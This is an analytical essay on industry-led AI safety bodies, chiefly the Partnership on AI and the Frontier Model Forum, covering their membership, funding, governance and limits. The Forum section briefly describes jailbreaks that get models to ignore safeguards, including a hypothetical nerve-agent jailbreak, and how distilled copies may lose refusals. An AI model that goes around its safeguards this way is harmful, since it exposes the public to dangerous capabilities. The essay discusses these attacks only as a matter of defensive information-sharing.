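# Industry-led AI safety bodies: why joint company initiatives stall and what makes them last

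## What an industry safety body is and why companies join, stay out or leave

Industry self-regulation means that companies, or a body they created, write the companies' rules and sometimes enforce them. American film ratings and British advertising codes work this way, and the world's first toy-safety standard came from a toy makers' association in 1976. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 such schemes by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that membership is often voluntary, but a law can require it. An industry may write, monitor and enforce its rules alone, or share those jobs with a government.

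AI companies have repeatedly set up, or tried to set up, joint bodies of this kind to make their systems safer. The attempts differ mainly in how much members must do and what happens to members that fail to do it.

### Four forms

A discussion forum is the least demanding kind of industry safety body. Companies meet to exchange information, pool research and publish advice, but members don't have to follow the advice. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI systems, classifies the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum as self-regulation. Both began as something close to discussion forums.

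A pledge is a public promise that each company signs and then carries out on its own. Leading AI developers made one at the White House in July 2023 and another around the Seoul AI summit in 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the signatories selected themselves, and no institution can make a laboratory change, delay or withdraw a product. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the result as a minimum standard for the companies that signed, which does not bind any others.

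A standards body writes technical requirements and leaves customers, certifiers or lawmakers to require compliance. The toy standard was voluntary until the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made it binding. The European Union's AI Act divides the work in the same way. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), technical standards and codes of practice translate the Act's broad duties into concrete ones, and industry has a large part in shaping both.

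A self-regulatory organisation has the most power over its members. It is a private body that can make rules for them and discipline them, often under a public regulator. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers.

A body's name does not determine its form. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a "standards body", but The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the same plan as a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. The two differ because only a self-regulatory body could punish a member. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight.

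### What counts as a stall

An industry safety body stalls if it misses its announced launch date, loses members, or produces no rules that change what members do. A missed launch is the easiest of these to spot, but it doesn't always mean the body has failed. Losing members does the most damage when the body was set up to change the conduct of the companies that leave, or relied on their dues to keep running.

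It is much harder for outsiders to tell when a body has survived but has no effect, because it still has an office, staff and an annual report. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012. A government survey the next year found that lenders were not fully complying, and the OECD review records the episode as a failure of self-regulation. Bowen (2019) describes mounting evidence that industry-led schemes too often fail to fix the problem they were created to address. The OECD's case studies are more positive, but most of those schemes had not been independently evaluated, and the selection leaves out areas where self-regulation had not worked. A body's age and number of members are therefore weak evidence that it has had any effect.

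### Why rivals want a joint body

Companies that compete for the same customers have reason to keep their distance from each other, but also to worry about each other's mistakes. If outsiders cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, an accident at the careless firm lowers their opinion of both. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, call this shared reputation, which no single firm owns and any firm can ruin, a "reputation commons".

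They tested the idea on the American chemical industry, using data on 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000 and 92 industrial accidents that injured or killed someone. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of firms that were not at fault moved from their expected value over the following five days. Before December 1984, an average accident took about 0.3% off the shares of other firms in the same line of business. That month, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the next five years the average loss was about 1.1%. After the industry launched a joint programme called Responsible Care at the end of 1989, the loss was negligible.

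The before-and-after pattern is good evidence, but the baseline is thin because only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of the disaster could explain the pattern and found no sign that they did. A larger limitation is that share prices reflect what investors expect, not what happens inside a plant. Earlier studies of the same programme had found that its members cut pollution no faster than other firms. Barnett and King suspect that plant tours, local outreach and a coordinated response after accidents explain the calmer reaction, though they did not measure how much of this members did. So a joint body can benefit an industry without making it any cleaner, and companies may be content with one that the public would call a failure.

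The precondition for sharing a reputation in this way, that outsiders struggle to tell companies apart, seems to hold for AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how leading developers build, test and safeguard their systems. The chemical figures don't show how large the effect would be for AI companies.

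Companies also join because a joint body may forestall regulation. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, treats the threat of future regulation as the most obvious pressure on firms to act together. The OECD review describes a clear example involving American mobile operators. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission proposed rules against "bill shock", or unexpectedly large phone bills. The operators' trade association revised its consumer code, and the Commission put its rules on hold while reserving the right to act if companies broke the code.

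A company that joins a safety body to prevent a law has less reason to pay its dues once the law looks unlikely. In January 2025, a US executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes as loosening the outside constraint on laboratories.

### Why a company stays out: free-riding

A company may want a joint safety body to exist without wanting to join it. By staying out, it can free-ride, which means benefiting from other companies' restraint without restraining itself. A small example shows how strong this temptation can be.

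Suppose there are five firms. Each can spend 10 on a safeguard, and each safeguard is worth 4 to every one of the five, the spender included, because it makes an industry-wide scandal less likely. A firm that acts alone pays 10, gets back 4 and loses 6. If all five act, each pays 10, gets back 20 and gains 10. Everybody would prefer the second outcome, but look at the choice from the position of a single firm:

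| Other firms that buy the safeguard | Result if this firm buys | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

The firm is 6 better off keeping its money in every row, whatever the other firms do, so their good intentions do not close the gap. Closing it requires a benefit worth at least 6 that only members get, or a penalty of at least 6 for breaking the rules. In general, the gap equals the cost of the safeguard minus the part of its benefit that comes back to the firm that paid for it.

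Although the benefit and the penalty are interchangeable in theory, a voluntary body has trouble with penalties because, as Lenox observes, a firm can escape punishment by resigning. The body can therefore take no more from a member than the member would lose by leaving. If membership is worth 2 to a firm, a fine of 6 gives it a reason to quit. Antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves, also stops members from acting together against a company that stays outside. Resigning is a harder way out when a government makes membership a condition of doing business, which the OECD review reports is the case for some financial services.

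In Barnett and King's data, Responsible Care had this problem. The programme reduced the harm that a member's accident did to other firms, but members got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. Barnett and King leave open why any firm paid for it, but the table suggests part of an answer. Three firms that all buy the safeguard gain 2 each, which is better than nothing. If each believes that the scheme would collapse if it left, each has a reason to stay, even though the two outsiders gain 12 each for free. Lenox cites a model by Segerson and Dawson with similar logic, and adds that in chemicals the firms that held the effort together were large and heavily committed to the industry, so more of the benefit came back to them. Such a group is stable but fragile, because if one of the three firms leaves, the other two lose 2 each and have no reason to continue.

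### Why the wrong companies join: adverse selection

An industry safety body that checks its members loosely tends to attract the companies that most need its label and least meet its standard, a problem called adverse selection.

Suppose signing up costs 2 in fees and paperwork, and nobody audits the signatories. The label is worth 5 to a poor performer, which needs something to show customers and courts, but only 1 to a good performer, which can already point to its record. The poor performer gains 3 by signing, while the good performer would lose 1 and stays out, so only poor performers carry the label. Lenox reports that dirtier firms did tend to join Responsible Care. He also suggests that being associated with them could damage a clean firm's reputation, which would give a good performer that had joined early a reason to leave.

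Audits are the standard remedy. In the example, an audit keeps the poor performer out but doesn't by itself give the good performer a reason to join. If the audit forces the poor performer to meet the standard, at a cost of 7 on top of the 2 for signing up, joining loses it 4 and it stays out. The good performer still loses 1, or more if it has to help pay the auditor, so it will join only if the audit makes the label believable enough to be worth more than it costs. Barnett and King, following the economist Michael Spence, list the conditions for a credible label. Membership must be too expensive for weak firms but worthwhile for strong ones, somebody credible (usually an outside auditor) must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish firms individually.

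Lenox sorts companies into four types. Leaders join and do the work, laggards join but don't, loners stay out but improve on their own, and free riders stay out and do nothing. He proposes to deal with laggards through monitoring backed by expulsion, but this does nothing about free riders and may add to their number. A body short of members has reason to make membership less demanding, even though stricter requirements may be needed to deal with laggards. Barnett and King see the same conflict. They suggest that a scheme may need weak enforcement to attract members, while its standing with outsiders may depend on looking strict.

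### Conflict of interest

Even a body with the right members has to decide who does its work, and the people who know the industry best usually earn their living from it. A conflict of interest exists when the people who set or apply a rule stand to gain or lose from its content. In a joint company body, such a conflict can arise at three points.

The first is writing the rule. Companies know what is technically possible, which is a good reason to involve them, but they also know which requirement would cost them most. The OECD review warns that an industry may weaken a standard until enough companies will accept it, and that a few dominant firms may shape a scheme in their own favour.

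A safety body's next task is to judge compliance. Responsible Care relied heavily on members' self-reports. Frontier developers are in a similar position today even when they invite outside assessors, because, according to Brundage and colleagues, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on confidential information.

An external auditor, an outside organisation that checks whether a company meets a stated standard, also has a conflict of interest if it depends on fees from the companies it examines. It has a reason to be lenient, and companies can shop around for an auditor that is. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could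 withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. These ideas are sensible, though several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have a stake in the demand for audits.

### Five questions

Five questions bring these problems down to facts that one can look up about any joint body.

1. Who may join? A narrow membership leaves more free riders outside. A broad one lets in more laggards and makes agreement on a demanding rule harder.
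2. Who pays? The answer shows whose departure the body could not afford, and whether its auditors depend on the companies they check.
3. Who decides? Votes may belong to the companies alone, or to a board on which outsiders can outvote them.
4. What does a breach cost? The sum to compare it with is what the member saves by cheating, and in a voluntary body it cannot exceed what the member would lose by walking out.
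5. Who stands behind the body? A government backstop is a public authority that can step in, or threaten to, if self-regulation fails. It can be as firm as a licence that depends on membership or as loose as a regulator's habit of watching. Governments had a formal part in developing fewer than half of the schemes in the OECD review, but in several of the others, especially in advertising, officials advised and kept watch behind the scenes.

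## The Partnership on AI, a forum of companies and civil society

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, to develop good practice in AI. AI Business' *Baidu Becomes First Chinese Member Of Global AI Ethics Group* (2018) names all six. The Verge's *Apple joins research group for ethical AI with fellow tech giants* counts five, presumably because DeepMind belonged to Google. Apple joined in January 2017, but the Partnership on AI's *Funding Disclosure*, a note attached to one of its studies, also describes it as a founding partner.

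Unlike an ordinary trade association, the Partnership invited its likely critics to join. Human-rights groups, universities and news organisations are members alongside the companies, and non-profits hold half the seats on its board. Its history therefore gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve with votes in a body that has no power over its members.

### An equal board and a loose promise

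The Partnership on AI says its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profits. Six people from civil society, universities and philanthropy joined the first board. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, and Google and DeepMind shared one that alternated between them every year.

The board has equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, so if it decides by simple majority, neither side can outvote the other. This protects the non-profits, but it also gives the companies a veto whenever they vote together. Company employees have also chaired the board. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was chair from 2017 to 2023, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. By 2025 the chair was Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research.

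Members promise very little. The Verge (2018) reported that joining involved no legally binding commitments, and that companies only had to "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the Partnership's tenets. This wording requires only effort and sets no minimum, so in practice a company that hardly tries has still kept its promise. The Partnership can publish advice and bring people together, but it cannot make a member follow that advice, change a product or release a test result. A member that ignores the advice risks little more than embarrassment in front of the other partners.

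### Baidu leaves

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in October 2018 as the Partnership's first Chinese member. The Partnership then had a little over 70 partners and hoped to recruit more in China.

Baidu left the Partnership in June 2020. Knight reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that the company had apparently cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. But in its public statement, as carried by the Indian government portal IndiaAI, Baidu said it shared the Partnership's vision and was still discussing whether to renew.

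Knight also pointed to worsening relations between the United States and China, which were making it harder for companies in the two countries to work together. Nothing on record proves that politics drove the decision. But the fee and politics could both have contributed, because a company judges a fee by what it gets in return, and an American-led forum probably had less to offer a Chinese company in 2020 than in 2018.

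The Partnership on AI's 2025 list of partners does not include Baidu or any other large Chinese AI developer. The Partnership did welcome Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, in a group of ten new members.

### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international digital-rights group, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It had joined in the hope of affecting corporate behaviour. In its resignation letter, it acknowledged that it had learned from other members, but said it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also said that the Partnership had not got companies to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role within the Partnership was shrinking.

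In its letter, Access Now also complained about what a body with such a mixed membership could agree to publish. It wanted human-rights impact assessments and outright prohibitions, including a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership's publications could never match that position. Earlier in 2020, the Partnership on AI had published an explainer on facial recognition that took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Access Now had welcomed the explainer for clearing up definitions and misconceptions, while repeating its call for red lines.

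Agreement was out of reach because members had opposing interests in facial recognition. VentureBeat (2020) reported that three members, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported campaigns for bans, while two others, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the world's best-known sellers of the technology. More than half of the Partnership's 100-odd member organisations were non-profits or rights groups by then, but this majority gives them little advantage because the Partnership works by consensus and its board is split evenly.

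Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and that more results would follow over the next year. Asked about facial recognition, she replied that the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect, and isn't always the right body to take a stance.

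That last point is reasonable, but it leaves the suspicion that the Partnership considers a topic unsuitable when its members have a financial stake in it. The Partnership had taken sides on other topics. It had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, and had argued for special visas for AI researchers, which would suit any company that hires them. But it had done no research on the concentration of power in large technology companies.

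Lyons's evidence of changed behaviour was thin. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge, which shows only that they were willing to join a research exercise. She also referred to work on fairness and transparency that she believed had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but declined to name the companies. Amazon and Microsoft both suspended sales of facial recognition to police in June 2020, during huge street protests in the United States. The timing suggests that the protests prompted the suspensions, and VentureBeat attributed no role to the Partnership.

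### Who pays

The founding companies paid for the Partnership's early years. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* lists multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. The tax filings show what happened afterwards, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
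| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

The Partnership ran five deficits in a row, totaling $7.3 million. Bookkeeping may be part of the explanation. American charities generally record a multi-year grant when the donor promises it, so the large surpluses of 2017 and 2018 may include money that the founders meant the Partnership to spend later. Still, the deficits could not have continued for long, because by the end of 2023 the Partnership's net assets covered about ten months of spending. Revenue rose by 40% in 2024, which ended the run of deficits, but a large multi-year grant could inflate a single year's revenue in the same way.

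The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists 53% of the organization's 2025 revenue as corporate and 47% as philanthropic. The filings do not separate corporate from foundation revenue. The Partnership has since received more philanthropic money, including a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations.

The Partnership on AI received $33.3 million in contributions between 2020 and 2024, much of it from large donors, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024. The form requires a charity to add up whatever each donor gave beyond 2% of the charity's total support, a threshold of about $700,000 over the five years. The excess came to $15.0 million, or 45% of all contributions. Large donors must have given more than that, because the sum leaves out the first $700,000 from each of them and all gifts from government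 bodies and publicly supported charities. The return does not name the donors, and some may be foundations.

The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, which donors cannot earmark for a project, so that no company can buy a study or steer the agenda. This deals with the crudest form of influence, but companies can still stop giving. More than half of the Partnership's revenue comes from companies, so it could not easily afford to lose several of them at once, and staff know which topics might drive them away without being told.

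### What it has produced

The Partnership publishes a lot for an organisation that employed 28 people in 2024. Its 2025 publications included three reports on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), guidelines on collecting demographic data, and reports on how companies disclose AI's effects, including those on workers.

The Partnership's work on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made or altered by AI, comes closest to tracking what members do. It wrote a framework of responsible practices, and 18 organisations that support the framework submitted case studies. The last round, in 2025, came from Google and two civil-society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa. Describing how they handled a real case demands more of supporters than signing does. But the case studies have the same weakness as Responsible Care's self-reports, because supporters write them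 themselves. A company is unlikely to submit a case in which it ignored the framework.

The Partnership has also written guidance for companies that deploy foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. In 2025 it published a progress report on how providers document the effects of their models after release. The report describes the difficulties and makes some recommendations, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cited it in a report of its own. The citation suggests that officials read the Partnership's work, but it doesn't show whether any developer changed its practice in response.

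The Partnership may have more influence through law. It lists its contribution to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among its 2025 policy work. The AI Act backs the code, so a recommendation included in it would carry more weight than the Partnership could give it alone. But many other organisations also contributed, so it is difficult to tell how much the Partnership changed the code.

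All the evidence that members changed their conduct thus comes from the Partnership or its members. The Partnership may have had effects that outsiders can't see, since a conversation that leads a company to drop a bad idea leaves no public trace. But after ten years, one would hope for at least a few cases in which a named company made a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made.

### Did it lose momentum?

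The Partnership on AI is still growing. It had about 70 partners in 2018, more than 100 in 2020, and more than 140, across 17 countries, when it announced the ten new partners. Its *Annual Report 2025* reports that it gained 13 partners and two directors during the year. The Partnership also launched two steering committees, a European one and one on the use of AI in large organisations, and an advisory council of researchers. In April 2026 it announced five more partners, including the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group. Its budget has not kept pace, and it spent slightly less in 2024 than in 2020, before allowing for inflation.

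Some major AI companies and rights groups were missing from the Partnership's membership list in 2025. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were partners, but Anthropic and xAI were not, even though Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a director of the Partnership in 2017. The ACLU was still a member, but Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, were no longer listed. They may have left for different reasons from Access Now, or from each other, but a forum meant to bring companies together with their critics is less useful when prominent critics are absent.

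The Partnership on AI's recent work also focuses more on organisations that use AI than on those that build the most capable models. In February 2026, for example, it announced a forum on AI governance in large businesses, co-hosted by the bank JPMorganChase. Meanwhile, the leading developers have moved their joint safety efforts first to a narrower body founded in 2023 and then to a White House accord in 2026.

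The natural defence of the Partnership is that it was built to convene, so it should not be blamed for failing to discipline Amazon. It describes its job as bringing different groups together, sharing knowledge and producing research and practical guidance, and it still does all of these. The loose promise also has a benefit, since a stricter one might have kept the companies away and left the rights groups with no companies to argue with.

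I think this defence succeeds against the charge of lost momentum, but not against the charge of having little effect.

The Partnership's leaders have said it should do more than bring its members together. In 2020 Lyons spoke of moving industry practice "in meaningful ways", and in the 2025 annual report her successor, Rebecca Finlay, called the Partnership a trusted source of "accountability" as well as guidance. Because the Partnership cannot require anything of its members, it can hold them to account only by publicly naming those that fall short, but it has rarely disclosed even which members contributed to its policy papers.

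## The Frontier Model Forum, a body limited to frontier developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an American non-profit for joint work on AI safety. Only frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, can join. Unlike the Partnership on AI, the Forum does not include the companies' critics. A small group with similar problems should find it easier to agree on something specific, but it is also less likely to include anyone who would object to an agreement that benefits only the companies.

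### Who gets in

The founders first defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models", according to the launch announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* uses a more practical definition, which requires a frontier model to outperform all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leader by up to a year and still qualify. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broad to bring in more companies that could contribute.

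The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three tests, the first of which is capability. The second is a record of safety. An applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support outside research. It must also have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The third is commitment, which means taking part in the Forum's activities and helping fund its safety work for at least three years.

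The Forum's membership criteria are much stricter than the Partnership's request that companies "endeavor" to uphold its tenets, because applicants have to show evidence. But most of that evidence is about procedures. A company can pass with reviews that could delay a model but never have, and the criteria don't include a later check that members still meet them.

The Forum doesn't say who assesses membership applications, and gives applicants only an email address. Representatives of the member companies make up its board, so existing members presumably decide whether a competitor qualifies. That would be a conflict of interest, and the "track record of safety" criterion is vague enough for members to use it to keep out a rival, though there is no documented case of them doing so.

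Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, appeared before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), his written evidence, lists them. Keeping every member for three years is a better record than the Partnership's, but the three-year minimum funding commitment makes it less impressive. If that minimum applied to Amazon and Meta, their commitment runs until 2027.

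Several large developers do not belong to the Forum, including Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. There is no documented reason for any of these absences. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026, during the argument over a new standards body, Cohere's chief executive accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The accusation doesn't show that Cohere had ever applied to the Forum or been turned down.

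### Run and paid for by its members

Under US tax law, the Forum is a business association, or 501(c)(6) organisation. Meserole runs it, the board oversees him, and members' fees fund it. It has a policy against lobbying.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company. At least four work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in such jobs can represent their companies to governments, but they probably don't decide when a model is ready for release.

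The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, when it averaged $500,000 per member. The Partnership on AI, by comparison, took in $9 million in 2024. Half a million dollars is so little to these companies that none is likely to leave over the fee, as Baidu apparently left the Partnership, but fees this low don't fund much work. Between 55% and 61% of the Forum's spending in those two years went on programmes, and most of the rest went on administration.

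The Frontier Model Forum originally planned to give outsiders a larger role. In its launch text, kept in *Our purpose*, it promised an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy. In 2024 the Forum still said, in an earlier version of *Our mission*, that a global advisory board would inform its work. By September 2026 its description of its governance no longer mentioned one.

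Outside experts can improve the Forum's papers. Biosafety specialists from outside the companies, for example, joined regular working-group meetings that shaped three of them. But outside experts have no vote on which subjects the Forum takes up.

### Technical reports and shared thresholds

Much of the Forum's published work concerns frontier AI frameworks, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. The Forum has published technical reports on assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, reducing risks and using third-party assessors. It added one on advanced cyber risks in February 2026 and a shorter paper on securing AI agents that June.

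The Forum's most specific work is on biology. A May 2025 paper describes an emerging consensus among companies on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A shared threshold is useful because a company that sets its own can always set it just above its latest model's abilities. But the word "may" leaves each company to decide what to do when a model crosses the threshold.

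Another paper, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: results for the public, results for trusted experts only, and results a company should keep to itself. Detailed results help outsiders check a company's claims, but they could also show an attacker what a model can do. A company might also withhold a result because it is embarrassing, and outsiders who cannot see the result cannot tell whether the reason was security or embarrassment.

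The Forum says it has played "a key role in pioneering" frontier AI frameworks. Its annual report supports this claim with a list of papers but does not identify any member that changed its framework because of them. Formal standards might eventually give the papers more influence. Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum contributes to standards work and cited a draft American standard for managing the risks of frontier AI.

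### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders helped set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for independent research on testing and safeguarding advanced models. The Forum describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. The money came from the four founding companies and from the philanthropic backers Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations.

The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and a little over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025, for a total of about $9.2 million. The Forum reports more than $10 million in total research funding, without a breakdown, and the difference may be grants made outside the two rounds. By either figure, most of the fund's money has been given out. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. Its annual report mentions no new pledges.

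One grant led to the Virology Capabilities Test, which shows why shared funding can be worthwhile. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the test to measure how well a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. It has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, and safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. A company could have commissioned such a test for itself, but outsiders would then have had more reason to suspect it of choosing questions its own model would fail, because a low score on this test is reassuring.

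The fund was more independent at first, when the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed it. The Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. An association of AI developers now chooses which researchers get money to study the dangers of its members' products. Nobody seems to have planned this, and no evidence suggests that the Forum has steered grants away from subjects awkward for its members. Still, a researcher who hopes for a second grant has a reason to soften criticism of those members, and appointing another outside manager would have avoided this problem.

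### How members share warnings

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

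- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or corrupted training data
- threats, such as the identity or methods of someone trying to break into a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously in dangerous ways

Suppose one member discovers a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent. Sharing is voluntary, so the member first decides whether to tell the others. It must then check that the information falls under the agreement, which covers only major risks to public safety and national security. This jailbreak clearly qualifies, though one that merely made a chatbot swear would not. The member sends the details through the Forum's confidential channel, and the other companies can try the jailbreak on their own models.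 The Forum's published descriptions don't mention any duty for those companies to fix what they find or to report back.

Intellectual property and antitrust law both limit what companies share. An antitrust lawyer is unlikely to object to a warning about a nerve-agent jailbreak but might object to a discussion of release dates. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements address both areas of law, but Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when information that a company volunteers to the government might become public.

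The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared every agreed type of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used this material to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures for how many warnings members sent, how many companies sent them or how many fixes followed. Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret makes sense, but publishing these totals would reveal little sensitive information.

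The agreement is probably the Forum's best answer to free-riding, because developers outside the group can read the technical reports for free but don't get the warnings. But a warning protects the public only from the models of companies that receive it. In its February update, the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would protect more people but make membership a little less valuable.

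Governments and civil society are also outside the channel, although the Forum's founding mandate was to create secure ways of sharing information among companies and with governments and others. Meserole points out that many developers have their own voluntary arrangements with the US government. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) published a paper describing how a developer might brief an agency on a new capability or on early results from its internal tests, informally and on mutually agreed terms.

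The Frontier Model Forum web version of the same paper separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. The distinction matters because disclosure is voluntary. A company loses little by warning its rivals about a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, but it may lose a great deal by disclosing an accident of its own, which is the kind of event a regulator would most want to hear about. A duty to report would cover such accidents, but the Forum cannot impose one.

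### Model copying: safety or commerce?

The Forum's most visible cooperation in 2026 concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up the stronger model's abilities. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival can also do it without permission, by sending a model many questions and training on the answers. The Forum calls this adversarial distillation.

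In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. They aimed to detect copying that broke their terms of service.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) argues that copying is a safety risk because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. If a model can write attack code but refuses to do so for criminals, a copy of it might comply. Meserole adds that foreign governments could use the copied abilities against the United States, and that if the copier releases its model openly, anyone can use it without a company watching for misuse.

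The argument is sound within limits, but the evidence is too weak to justify the level of alarm. Meserole cites a report that attackers had used models from DeepSeek, which American companies accuse of copying their models. The attackers' use of DeepSeek's models doesn't show that any copied abilities made the attacks possible.

The companies have an obvious commercial motive, because training a frontier model is expensive and a competitor that can reproduce much of it cheaply can undercut the original. In its brief *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the cooperation as a defence against industrial espionage and the theft of proprietary information.

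The Forum's definitions also depend more on ownership than on danger. It treats distillation within a company or under a permissive licence as authorised, and says that adversarial distillation often breaks a developer's terms of use. A rival that copied a model without permission would still have broken those terms even if it then added excellent safeguards, while a researcher who distilled an open-weight model under a permissive licence would not have, even with no safeguards at all.

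So the work serves both purposes, and that overlap explains why it started. In the earlier example of five firms, a safeguard cost its buyer more than it returned. Catching a copier is much more profitable because it protects the company's own revenue, and a warning from a rival makes copiers easier to catch. This kind of cooperation is weak evidence of whether the same companies would accept a rule that delayed their own products.

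### The AI Alliance and open models

American companies were also divided over openly released models. In December 2023, five months after the Forum's launch, IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance to promote open development of AI. Its more than 50 initial members included chip makers, universities and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, but none of the Forum's four founders.

The two groups' founders had different businesses. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI mainly offered access to models hosted on their own or a partner's computers. Meta released the trained parameters of its main models for anyone to download and run, and IBM sold services built around open software.

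A safety rule can affect these two kinds of company very differently. The Forum's membership criteria, for instance, refer to delaying or suspending deployment. Both kinds can delay a release, but a company that controls access to its model can switch it off later, while one that has published an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. Rules written by companies that control access could easily put open-weight developers at a disadvantage, even unintentionally, so those developers had a good reason to organise separately. Conversely, a body that exists to promote openness is unlikely to recommend that its members keep a dangerous model closed.

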